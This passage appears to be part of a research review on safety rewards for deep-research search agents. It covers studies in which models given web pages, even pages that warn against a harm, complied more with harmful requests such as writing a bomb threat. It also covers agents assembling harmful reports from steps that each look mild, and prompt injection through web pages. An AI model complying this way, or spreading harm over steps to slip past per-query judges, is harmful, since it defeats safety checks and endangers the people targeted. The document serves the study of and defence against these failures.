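Leaving safety out of the reward could do more damage here than in training on trivia, although this is an inference, not an experimental result. Some of DR Tulu's training questions come from real users, who are more likely than trivia writers to ask about something dangerous. If a harmful request got into the training set, the software would search the web for it, and GPT-4.1 might turn the results into grading criteria. Training would then reward the agent for including operational detail.

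Testing safety rewards at this scale would take a lot of compute. The final DR Tulu run took 27,000 GPU hours, about 150 times as many as Shen and colleagues needed to train a question-answering agent with safety rewards. But Shao and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could compare the harmful output of Qwen3-8B with that of the finished agent without repeating the training.

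### Pages that warn against the harm

The agents in the SafeSearch and COMPASS studies searched a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018. In a May 2026 study, Nawal and colleagues tested models with real web pages. They paired 1,405 web addresses with 320 harmful behaviours, such as writing a bomb threat. To find the pages, one model wrote search queries for Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. Another model rated each page from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the behaviour and for its stance, which ranged from opposing the behaviour to directly enabling it.

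The researchers gave eight open models a harmful request and the address of a page to open. The models received saved copies of the pages so that they all saw the same text. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page the model opened | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Relevant, opposes the behaviour | 2.25 |
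| Relevant, neutral | 2.71 |
| Relevant, directly enables the behaviour | 2.91 |

Even pages that warned against the harm raised the average score by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25. This percentage understates the change because the scale starts at 1, the score for a refusal. Measured from there, the average rose by more than half. Scores rose in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five. Scores also rose in all six commercial models tested, but by less than 0.1 points in three of them, which refused most of the requests anyway.

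In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no web page to read. After opening a page for fire wardens about evacuating buildings, it wrote a detailed threat. The page contained no such text, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew. When the researchers masked words related to the harmful subject but kept a page's warnings, the models went back to refusing.

Summarising the pages first, as many research agents do, still left average harmfulness 0.58 points higher than with no page. A safety filter applied only to the pages flagged 39% of the most enabling ones and 19% of those that opposed the behaviour. Filtering by content would therefore miss most of the pages that made the models more harmful.

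These results don't necessarily mean the web is far more dangerous than Wikipedia. Neutral pages caused an increase about four-fifths as large as the most enabling pages did, and encyclopedia articles are mostly neutral. This fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that switching from Wikipedia to the web lowered refusal rates by only about two points. But unrelated pages had no harmful effect, and a web search is more likely than a search of an old copy of Wikipedia to find a page that matches an unusual request.

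The models in the experiment also didn't have to choose their own queries or sources, as a deep-research agent does. In a separate check without an address in the prompt, 10 of 11 models called the retrieval tool for at least 5% of the harmful behaviours, and six did so for more than a quarter. An agent built for research would probably search more often.

The main concern for safety rewards is that agents trained with a Wikipedia index never practise handling an instruction manual or a forum post about committing fraud. The SafeSearch and COMPASS results therefore can't show whether the agents would stay as safe on the open web. A query that a judge labels safe might return a history of money laundering from Wikipedia but a working guide to it from the web, and the query-level reward would be the same in both cases.

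### Harm that builds up over many searches

Some harm comes from combining facts that are harmless separately. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the example of personal information. A person's address, interests and family relationships may each reveal little, but an agent that collects them from several websites can assemble a detailed picture of that person's life. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, found that deep-research agents wrote harmful reports in response to requests the underlying models refused, and that harm built up over steps that each looked mild.

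A judge that sees one query at a time would probably label every search for such a profile safe. Seeing the user's request helps a judge recognise harm. Nawal and colleagues had a safety model assess requests and pages together, and it flagged 86% of the pairs with the harmful request included, but only 35% when a neutral instruction to summarise the page replaced it. An agent's individual queries often resemble that neutral instruction because they omit the purpose of the research.

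Zhan and colleagues' query reward has a further problem with long rollouts. Because it discounts later queries, an unsafe first query lowers the reward by 0.0175 points but an unsafe fiftieth query lowers it by only 0.0001, even though the late queries may be the ones that complete a dangerous plan. Safe queries can also outweigh an unsafe one. After three safe queries, an unsafe fourth still leaves the total query reward slightly positive.

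Removing the discount would make late queries count, but false alarms would matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of legitimate queries, a legitimate rollout has a 6% chance of at least one false alarm with three queries and a 64% chance with 50. If a single flag failed the whole report, the agent would learn to avoid long research on any sensitive subject.

### Where a safety term could go

A developer could apply a safety term to the report, to the whole set of queries, or to each step. These three designs follow from how the rewards work, but no study of safety rewards for search agents has tested them on long reports.

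The simplest change to the report's reward is to add a rubric criterion that penalizes harmful content, such as enough detail to carry out a crime. The penalty has to be large. In the money-laundering example, the positive weights add up to 6. If the new criterion has a weight of −2, a harmful report that meets every positive criterion still scores 0.67, while a bare refusal scores 0. The weight must be −6 or lower for the harmful report to score no better than the refusal.

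The safety criterion also has to be in the initial rubric, because Shao and colleagues discard an added criterion when all the rollouts get the same score on it. An added safety criterion would therefore disappear once every report passed or every report failed.

Alternatively, the developer could multiply the rubric score by a safety score, as Yuan and colleagues do for helpfulness in safe-completion training. Rubric scores can be negative, though, and a safety score of zero would raise a negative score to zero, so the developer would first have to set all negative scores to zero.

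A judge could read the user's request and all the agent's queries together, then give a single score. This could reveal that the agent was compiling a profile of a private person even if its report left out the most sensitive details. However, the agent might run nearly the same searches for a journalist investigating fraud as for a person planning it. Penalizing the queries heavily would discourage legitimate research, so it seems safer to give more weight to what the agent writes.

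**Each step.** A penalty on the whole set doesn't identify which search made the collection dangerous. A judge could instead estimate the harmfulness $H(c_t)$ of everything the agent has collected after search $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for that search would be

$$r_t=-\lambda\,[H(c_t)-H(c_{t-1})],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the estimates after four searches are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, starting from 0. Each of the first three searches loses 0.1 points and the fourth loses 0.5, even if its query looks harmless in isolation. The intermediate estimates cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total penalty depends only on the first and last estimates.

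As with the query-level reward, PPO could use these separate rewards to discourage the fourth search in particular, but ordinary GRPO could not. COMPASS already evaluates steps in the context of earlier ones, but its agents take at most six steps. Exploring a tree of much longer rollouts on the live web would take far more resources.

A reward computed on a single rollout cannot detect a user who spreads a harmful project over several separate reports. To catch such users, the developer would need to monitor how the deployed agent is used.

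### What OpenAI has disclosed about safety training

OpenAI has disclosed that it used safety data to train its deep-research model, whereas the academic paper DR Tulu does not report using any. OpenAI describes the kinds of behaviour it trained for in more detail than the rewards.

The most recent of these documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers a general-purpose model. Its discussion of safe completions includes a section on agentic safe completions, which suggests that OpenAI has extended the goal from final responses to agents' work.

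OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a model that combines deep research with the ability to operate a web browser. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful tasks, which under its policy include online research to find or infer personal data that people expect to remain private. Inferring such data is a clear example of how harmless facts can add up to harm. OpenAI also trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, and to resist prompt injection, in which instructions on a web page are meant to take control of the agent. SafeSearch's rewards for safe answers and queries don't directly address prompt injection.

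The deep-research system card, from February 2025, gives the most information about how safety training fits into the rest of training. The model learned to browse and write reports through reinforcement learning on some tasks with known answers and others with rubrics, with a reasoning model grading the results. OpenAI also trained the deep-research model on safety data from the earlier o1 model and on new data about browsing safety, including examples of prompt injection and requests for personal information.

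The card's description of training omits the proportion of harmful requests, the form of any safety reward, and whether the grader scored search queries as well as reports. So it is unclear whether OpenAI used anything like the query-level reward, or whether it trained for safety and research ability at the same time.

OpenAI made a second version of the deep-research model without the additional safety training, for internal research only. It compared the two versions on prompt injection, but for harmful requests the card describes comparing the released model with GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1, which differ from it in much more than safety training. Running the same harmful requests through both deep-research versions would give a better estimate of what the additional safety training achieved.
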